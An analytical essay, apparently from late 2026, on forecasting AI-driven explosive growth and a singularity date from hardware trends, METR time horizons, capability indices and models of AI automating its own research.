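Some tasks may be hard to automate, because they involve awkward physical work or because customers want a person to do them. If such tasks take up 10 per cent of working time and nothing can replace them, moving everybody into them would multiply output by ten at most, and growth would then depend on the size of the human population again. This rules out indefinite runaway growth, but it limits the size of the change more than its speed. A tenfold rise over twenty years would still be growth of 12 per cent a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown for long.

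AI workers need chips, electricity and buildings, and Sandberg notes that their numbers could quickly reach the limits of available resources, as human populations used to. An economy growing at 30 per cent a year becomes a hundred times larger in less than eighteen years, so even generous limits would soon matter. Construction time would limit growth sooner. If a power station takes five years to build, a workforce that depends on new power stations can't double every few months.

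A third difficulty is that research keeps getting harder. In Roodman's illustrative model, growth still tends to accelerate unless each doubling of technology cuts the yield of a dollar of research by a factor of about 500. The decline that Bloom and his colleagues measured corresponds to a factor of about eight, well below that threshold. But the threshold applies only when every other input responds to output, which copyable workers are supposed to make possible.

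Governments could also slow the process by requiring a human doctor or lawyer to sign off on decisions, refusing permission for data centres, or taxing AI labour. Such rules have delayed many technologies, and people who stand to lose their jobs would have strong reasons to ask for them. But to prevent rapid growth altogether, every large economy would have to keep the rules, even though any country that relaxed them would stand to gain a great deal.

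### Growth in the mid-2020s

None of this is visible yet in the figures for world output. The International Monetary Fund estimates that the world economy grew by a little over 3 per cent in both 2024 and 2025, slightly below the average for the two decades before the pandemic. Davidson writes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that Roodman's model gives even odds that output will be growing by 30 per cent a year by 2043. To get there from 3 per cent, the growth rate would have to double about every five years.

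Recent forecasts differ mainly over how much human work AI will replace. In 2025, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas expected AI to add a few tenths of a percentage point to yearly growth in income per person. They also charted a singularity, in which income shoots upwards, and human extinction, but saw little evidence for giving either much weight. The same year, the research group Epoch AI published GATE, a model in which output can be reinvested in computers that do more and more of the work, and growth becomes explosive once they can do most of it. Epoch AI offered the model as a way to explore assumptions, not as a prediction. In January 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that sustained growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year might be possible, which is still below the 30 per cent threshold.

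## Extending computing power and AI test scores to a human mark

The effects of AI would appear in world output only after firms had bought it and reorganized their work around it. A forecaster who wants an earlier signal can measure the machines themselves. The forecaster chooses a quantity that has grown steadily, such as the computing power that $1,000 buys, decides what level of it matches a human being, and extends the trend to the date when it reaches that level.

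If the quantity now stands at X, has to reach H and doubles every d years, the wait in years is

T = d × log₂(H/X)

Suppose $1,000 buys a trillion operations a second today, and this doubles every 18 months. Someone who thinks the brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second needs a thousandfold increase, which is about ten doublings, or 15 years. Someone who puts the brain at 10¹⁸ needs about twenty doublings, or 30 years. Their estimates of the brain differ by a factor of 1,000, but their dates differ by only 15 years. An error in the doubling time is more serious because it changes the whole wait proportionally. If doubling takes three years instead of 18 months, both waits double, to 30 and 60 years.

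### Moravec's estimates of the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec produced the best-known estimate of human-level computing power. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts with the retina, which detects edges and motion in about ten images a second, each with a million points. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second.

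He supported this figure with Deep Blue. Its chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 trillion instructions a second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Deep Blue and the world champion, Garry Kasparov, were nearly equal, so the estimate fits their match if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. Moravec found this plausible but had no separate measurement of it, so the check is weak. His estimate also assumes very efficient programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons, and simulating each neuron would probably take more computing power.

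Moravec's dates changed a good deal over the years, as he recounted in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

| Time of estimate | Brain, operations per second | Machine he had in mind | Date |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | about 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, given the effort that weapons laboratories receive | about 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
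| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | the 2020s, or about 2030 |

His estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, or fewer than seven doublings. The price he thought people would pay fell from a few billion dollars to $1,000, or more than twenty halvings, so most of the delay came from the lower price. By 1998 he thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. AI companies have since spent far more than that to train a single system.

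Between the last two rows, the estimated computing power needed to match the brain rose tenfold and the price of the machine expected to supply it fell tenfold. The forecast date hardly moved, because new data had shown the price of computing falling faster than before. According to Moravec, computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s.

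### Vinge's window

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he based his forecast of superhuman intelligence "largely" on the trend in computer hardware. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

Vinge showed no calculation, but he described a workshop that Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, held in August 1992. Most participants accepted an earlier estimate by Moravec that hardware equal to the brain was ten to forty years away, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's window falls just inside that range.

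One minority thought that the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power. Another thought they might fall short by a factor of ten billion, because a single neuron might do far more than most people assumed. If computing power doubled every 18 months, the first gap would close in 2007 and the second in about 2042. Vinge doubted that the trend would continue if the second minority was right.

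The window has four years left. AI systems have solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, but they remain worse than people at much other work, so the event Vinge described has not clearly happened. He also warned that the software would probably take many false starts, in which case self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become much more powerful than the brain.

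### Kurzweil's two dates

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by around 2020. He allowed most of the following decade for software, which he thought would come largely from scanning the brain and copying its methods. His date for human-level AI was 2029, by which time he expected a machine to pass the Turing test, meaning that a judge conversing by text could not tell it from a person.

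His date for the singularity, 2045, comes from the total computing power of the world's machines, not from his event-interval charts. His calculation was roughly as follows:

1. Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ operations a second make 10²⁶ in all.
2. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ operations a second, as much as all those brains together.
3. The world would be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing, enough for a billion such machines.
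4. The machines built in a single year would therefore have a billion times the power of all human brains.

The choice of a factor of a billion does not follow from the trend. Kurzweil expected that in the early 2030s the computing power of one year's new machines would equal that of all human brains. He did not call this the singularity, because he thought it would not yet be a profound expansion of intelligence. A forecaster who used equality as the threshold would get a date more than ten years earlier from the same curve.

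The calculation also depends on a very short doubling time. Going from equality to a billionfold advantage takes thirty doublings, and fitting them between the early 2030s and 2045 requires a doubling about every six months. The fastest pace in Moravec's record of computing since 1900 was a doubling every twelve months.

### Hardware and ability since 2020

Moravec's date for the hardware was about right. By the early 2020s, a graphics card costing around $1,000 could do roughly 100 trillion simple operations a second. No computer at that price had reached Kurzweil's higher mark by 2020. But the card alone was not a human-level machine, because a computer can do only what its software allows.

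Moravec knew this and expected most of the software to come from learning. Factories would train programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those in the robots, then copy the results into each robot. AI companies now work in a similar way, but they use far more computing power for training than he imagined, and they run their largest models in data centres.

His claim that computing power sets the pace of AI has held up better than the opposing view of his adviser, John McCarthy. In the 1970s McCarthy thought that existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed only some theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the errors of language models shrink along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power to train them. Companies then built far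 larger models, which could do things that earlier ones could not.

In a discussion published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), Hanson asked Moravec whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest one available to anyone. Hanson suggested that if computing power was what mattered, giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest could speed up AI. Companies have since done something like the first of these by concentrating huge amounts of computing on a few training runs.

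But hardware explains only part of AI progress. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A chart of computing power leaves out this progress and can also miss a change of pace. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that test scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, although training compute had not been growing any faster. METR attributed most of the change to AI's help with AI research.

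### METR's time horizon

Forecasters can avoid the problem with hardware by measuring what AI does. METR's main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled person, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks, and records how long the successful ones take. It then gives each AI system the same tasks, six times each, and fits a logistic curve to the results. In outline, the curve is

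p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If b were 1, the system would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long AI systems take to do them. When a system can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. Its chance of success also varies among tasks as long as the horizon, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

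| Model | Year | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

The figures for GPT-4, o3 and Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and those for GPT-2 and Opus 4.6 from *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). METR published the newest value on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year.

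From 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was about seven months. METR compared an exponential curve with a hyperbola for models up to March 2025 and found that the exponential fitted much better, so the trend alone does not imply a singularity date. The next table starts from 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and extends the trend to three possible human marks.

| Length of task | Working hours | Doublings needed | Date, doubling every 3.6 months | Date, doubling every 7 months |
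|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| One month | 167 | 2.1 | spring 2027 | autumn 2027 |
| One year | 2,000 | 5.6 | spring 2028 | end of 2029 |
| A 40-year career | 80,000 | 11.0 | end of 2029 | early 2033 |

A career is 480 times as long as a month, but at the faster pace, choosing one mark over the other changes the date by less than three years. Some forecasters have estimated a date for human-level AI directly from such a trend. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, for example, says the trend at the start of 2026 suggests a median of three years until human-level AI, but predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November update shows no slowing so far.

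Forecasts based on the longer trend have recently been too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast from January 2026 that put the horizon at 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20 per cent chance of it exceeding about 40 hours, or one working week. Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours within weeks of that forecast.

The individual measurements are imprecise. In March 2026 METR had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says the choice of tasks often leaves an error of a factor of two in either direction. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. By May it was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added longer tasks, but most of their human times are also estimates.

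A twofold error in the horizon matters little, since it shifts the projected date by only one doubling time. Errors in the trend are more worrying. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the AI models were mostly the same.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task gets harder by the same amount each time the time it takes people doubles. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

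This probably exaggerated progress in 2023 and 2024, when the leading models were moving through the easier part of the scale. It cannot explain the pace since then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of about an hour in early 2025, and the leading models reached a working week by September 2026. That is more than five doublings in about 18 months, all on the harder part of the scale.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

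METR's tasks are mainly about software. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, is broader because it combines many tests into one scale. In outline, it assigns an ability to each model and a difficulty to each test, then adjusts them until they best fit all the scores. A model that does well on hard tests gets a high number, even if other models have not taken all the same tests.

Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which shared the lead (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-6 Astra scored 169. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, and Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. The five-point rise in about two months was much faster than the trend, but a single release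 is not enough to establish a new trend.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80 per cent success. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, which matches METR's figure of 131 days. The two figures agree partly because the rule comes from models that METR had measured.

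The units of the index are arbitrary, so it has no natural human mark and no agreed score for the singularity. The trend from 174 would reach 200 in the autumn of 2028 and 250 in the spring of 2032, but a forecaster would need a reason to expect anything in particular to happen at either score.

Tests also stop being informative once the leading models get nearly everything right. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments that test how efficiently a system learns new skills. The best models scored under 1 per cent at the time. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9 per cent, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, although it got only 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software. The foundation said that even a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, because the puzzles are closed environments,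 unlike the real world. Epoch AI can extend its scale by adding harder tests, but the choice of tests then determines which abilities the index measures.

### Test scores and real work

All these measures favour work that a computer can mark. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, add that test makers often set the difficulty by what earlier AI could do, without comparing it to people, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. Code that passes an automatic check may still be unusable. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months* reports that software maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a widely used coding test.

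METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers to use. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at such work, since METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it. But METR has too few of these tasks to estimate a doubling time.

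Naam compares the trend with records of how AI performs inside the companies that make it. At an 80 per cent success rate, he finds a horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The index's estimates are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to each project. An expert who already knows the project might finish up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would still leave a factor of three or four to explain. Employees may also give better models harder and messier work, which would hide some of the improvement.

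If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, a forecaster could correct for it by adding five doublings, or about 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied. If so, real work has its own, longer doubling time, and no fixed correction will give the right date. Four months is a short period to judge from, but this objection is more serious than any error in the human mark.

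Epoch AI tested models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. Models with similar ability scores can also differ greatly in usefulness. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly level on Epoch's index, but GPT-6.2 Astra earned 65 per cent of the available marks on these tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 earned 82 per cent.

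The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. It measures the share of projects on which an AI system's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best system at first scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

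A forecaster who set the human mark at half of these projects would expect AI to reach it very soon. Under Epoch's standard for an employee, there is no trend in the number of tasks passed because AI has yet to pass any, although the best model's average score rose from 65 to 82 per cent between October and November.

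## Models of AI that speeds up AI research

Trends in test scores reflect research done mostly by people. If AI does a growing share of that research, scores should rise faster, and extrapolating from past scores will give too late a date. Several models estimate how much faster. Most of them produce a time lag that starts when a particular AI ability arrives, so a forecaster needs another source for the starting date.

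### Solomonoff's model

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published an early model of this kind in 1985. He expected machine intelligence to become cheaper than human intelligence. Training a capable machine would be expensive, but its owners could then copy it. They would use the copies in science and industry, including to design computers, and better computers would make the next machines cheaper still.

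In the equations Sandberg gives, C is the effective size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start.

C′ = Rx

x′/x = AC

R is the yearly spending on AI. If R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. In the second equation, computing power per dollar grows faster when more researchers are working on it. An initial doubling time of four years gives A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173.

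Differentiating the first equation gives C″ = Rx′ = AC × Rx = AC × C′. Since AC × C′ is also the rate at which AC²/2 changes, C′ and AC²/2 always differ by the same amount. At the start C is 1 and C′ is R, so the difference is R − A/2, and

C′ = A(C² − 1)/2 + R

Once C is large, the right-hand side is close to AC²/2, which is hyperbolic growth with φ = 2. Integrating 1/C′ from C = 1 to infinity gives the waiting time T. With k = 2R/A − 1,

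T = 2 arctan(√k)/(A√k) if k is positive

T = ln[(1 + m)/(1 − m)]/(Am), where m = √(−k), if k is negative

| Spending, R | k | Years until C is infinite | Sandberg's figure |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10.5 | 4.5 | 4.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 11.0 | 11.11 |
| 0.01 | −0.88 | 21.4 | 21.51 |

Sandberg's times are all slightly too long, perhaps because he solved the equation numerically in small steps.

Cutting spending to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long. Most of the wait passes before the feedback becomes noticeable. With R = 0.1, the community takes 5.3 years to double and 9.8 years to grow tenfold, and becomes infinite 1.2 years after that. If the extra researchers had no effect on the price of computing, the community would be only about 4.3 times its original size after 11 years.

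The model counts time from when machines near human ability first exist. The middle row of the table gives 2039 if they arrive in 2028 and 2059 if they arrive in 2048. The model also covers only one community of researchers. Sandberg thinks such a rapid rise in computing power would probably change the rest of society too, but the equations don't describe how.

### Moravec's equations and Kurzweil's doubt

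Moravec turned Vinge's argument into equations of a similar kind. In his first version, the world's knowledge X makes computers exponentially faster, so their speed is V = e^X. If a fixed number of people do all the research unaided, X grows at a constant rate and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If people and computers both contribute, then

X′ = 1 + e^X

Suppose computers now contribute 1 per cent as much to research as people do, and their speed doubles every 18 months. If the doubling continued at that rate, they would match people's contribution in about ten years. With the feedback included, X becomes infinite at almost exactly that time.

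Moravec came to think that V = e^X was far too optimistic. He tried versions in which each addition to knowledge improves computers less than the one before, and many of them still reached infinity. Two examples from Sandberg's survey lie close to the boundary:

- X′ = X(1 + log X) has the solution X = exp(e^t − 1), which grows extremely fast but is finite at every date.
- X′ = X(1 + log² X) has the solution X = exp(tan t), which becomes infinite when t reaches π/2.

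When X has doubled from its starting value of 1, the curve that stays finite is still growing faster than the curve that reaches a singularity. A forecaster who compared their growth rates early on would expect the wrong curve to reach a singularity.

In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, Kurzweil doubted that there was a theoretical reason to assume that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its size raised to a power above 1. He compared it to the internet, whose value to him rises only with the logarithm of the number of users, n. Since the internet serves n people, its total value grows as n log n. That leads to very fast growth without a singularity date. The analogy is loose, because the value of a network to its users need not behave like the speed of research by machines. But the disagreement is about the exponent, which researchers can try to measure.

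### Returns to research

Recent models hold hardware fixed and ask whether better software alone could keep research accelerating. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling S lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Let E be the cumulative research effort, meaning all the work done on AI software so far. The returns to research, r, are the number of times S doubles when E doubles:

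S ∝ E^r

If AI does all the research, the effort added each year is proportional to the number of AI researchers, and so to S. Then

E′ ∝ E^r

This is the equation X′ = gX^φ with r in place of φ, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

This is because research goes twice as fast after S doubles, but the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last one. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes 12 months for the first doubling after AI takes over.

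| r | First doubling, months | Second | Third | Fourth | Time until S is infinite |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.4 years |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 9.2 years |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | never |
| 0.8 | 12 | 14.3 | 17.0 | 20.2 | never |
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | never |

With r = 2, software doubles infinitely many times in under three and a half years. With r = 0.5, it doubles three times in seven years, and the fourth doubling takes another eight. A value just above 1 is hard to tell from one just below it at first, since the second doubling takes 10.7 months with the higher value and 14.3 months with the lower.

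To estimate r, one divides the number of times software efficiency doubled in a period by the number of times cumulative effort doubled. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency doubled about every eight months for language models, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. If cumulative effort doubled every year over the same period, r would be 1.5, with a range from about 0.9 to 2.4. If it doubled every six months, r would be 0.75. Nobody has a good record of the effort, and the estimate of r depends on whether one counts researchers, their wages or the computing they used.

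Estimates of r from other kinds of software also fall on both sides of 1. Researchers at Epoch AI put r at roughly 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and 1.4 for computer vision, both with wide margins of error. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded that the feedback could plausibly overcome diminishing returns. In a later paper that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of that range, each doubling would take almost three times as long as the last. At the top, the level of software would become infinite in about two and a half years. They also assumed that r falls as software approaches its limits, so progress in their model comes in a limited burst. The median is above 1, but the range is too wide to say with confidence that an explosion would happen.

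### Measurements inside AI companies

People still direct AI research, so nobody can yet observe the fully automated loop these equations describe. But companies and outside researchers can measure how much AI already contributes.

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Claude's share of the work is also different from the increase in speed. If Claude's 26 per cent took no human time and people moved to the remaining work, the work as a whole would go about 35 per cent faster.

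The volume of code is a worse guide to productivity. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data, including test scores for models it had not released. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have surprised them if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

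The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the 1.9-fold increase in pace has a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses gave increases of 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to tests than its rivals' models.

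METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* these could not explain why it had lasted. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The 80 per cent is METR's least certain figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions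 to training on its own.

The Indian Express reports that, in informal polls and interviews, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR had already explained why such answers deserve little weight. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge their own speed-up.

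Anthropic has set a warning threshold of two years of progress in one year, and said in August that its models had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already reached the threshold, though it agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

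OpenAI uses a different threshold. The Random Archivist's *2027* reports that in November OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for AI self-improvement. In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, "High" means roughly that a model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. The next level, "Critical", requires either a superhuman AI researcher or progress sustained at five times the 2024 pace. The "High" classification is therefore evidence that the model is a capable assistant, but it doesn't imply that the feedback can sustain itself.

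### Computing for experiments

AI systems that do research need computing power both to run and to test their ideas. If software improves while the number of chips stays fixed, more and more of these systems have to share the same computing power for experiments.

Suppose the pace of research is proportional to L^a K^(1−a), where L is the number of AI researchers, K is the computing available for experiments, and a is between 0 and 1. With K fixed, doubling L multiplies the pace by only 2^a. The equation for cumulative effort becomes E′ ∝ E^(ra), so progress accelerates only if r × a exceeds 1. This requires r to be above 2 if a is 0.5, or a to be above 0.83 if r is 1.2.

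Together, Anthropic's staff polls and METR's estimate would imply a severe bottleneck. If a twelvefold gain in researchers' productivity only doubled the pace of progress, a would be about 0.28, and r would have to exceed 3.6. More likely, much of the gap exists because the staff overestimated their gains or made them on tasks that weren't holding up the research.

Several things could weaken the bottleneck. Better algorithms often reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If that compute fell as fast as the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the condition would go back to r above 1. Better researchers may also choose more informative experiments, a skill forecasters call research taste. Companies also keep buying chips, so K is not fixed in practice. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, and testing those takes a large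 run no matter how many researchers there are.

The forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research, asked researchers how much faster they would work with many AI assistants but the same amount of computing. Astral Codex Ten reports that most said somewhat faster, but they were guessing about something nobody had tried. METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and found no sign that a shortage of data, ideas or computing for experiments would stop further progress within 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it was not confident in this conclusion. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion. Eth and Davidson think experiments are a serious obstacle but probably don't rule out an acceleration.

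### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote *AI 2027*, has the most detailed published model of the whole process. Its central quantity is effective compute, roughly the computing used to train AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI automates research in stages. It takes over coding first. This stage ends with what the project calls an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. AI then acquires research taste and eventually becomes a superhuman AI researcher. From then on, most progress comes from research done by AI.

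The project similarly defines this last threshold as the point at which a company would rather have its automated researchers and no people than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

The first version of the model estimated the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder from METR's time horizon. This was unsatisfactory because nobody knew what length of task corresponded to full automation. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Its simplest form needs only three numbers. If u is the uplift now, U is the uplift at which coding counts as automated, and u − 1 doubles every d months, the wait is

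T = d × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, used u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months. With these values, 4.2 doublings are required, which take 21 months from August 2026 and put the Automated Coder in May 2028. Each of the other rows in the table changes one of these numbers.

| Uplift now | Doubling time, months | Uplift needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
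| 2 | 5 | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 | 20 | spring 2030 |

The larger threshold, which comes from the project's full model, delays the date by only four months. Changing the present uplift from 4 to 1.04 moves the date by more than two and a half years. The figure of 4 is the average answer in an Anthropic survey from April 2026, and 1.04 is the lowest result of a METR study that probably missed programmers who expected AI to help them most. The formula leaves out any further acceleration from AI's own work, which the full model includes.

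The AI Futures Project has changed its dates repeatedly, in both directions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028 before *AI 2027* came out, and others on the team expected it later. In December, the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the forecast for full automation of coding another three to five years later. A major reason was that the new model assumed less help from AI before that point. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again.

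| Forecast made | Threshold event | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first 2026 update | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| First 2026 update | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

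The medians don't show how wide the uncertainty is. In August, Eli Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10 per cent chance that it would arrive after October 2070. All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

METR's report on Anthropic produced the largest single change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Roughly, they attributed 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 in METR's 1.9 to AI, which is about 0.7. A speed-up of 1.7 in overall progress implies a larger one in researchers' work, because part of progress comes from buying more computers, which AI assistance doesn't directly speed up.

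In August even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November. The team's medians for a superhuman AI researcher now run from May to November 2027. They reached them by comparing several methods:

- Extending the recent growth in research taste along a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty in the inputs.
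- Extending the uplift that AI company staff reported gave mid-2028.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it had automated gave late 2027.
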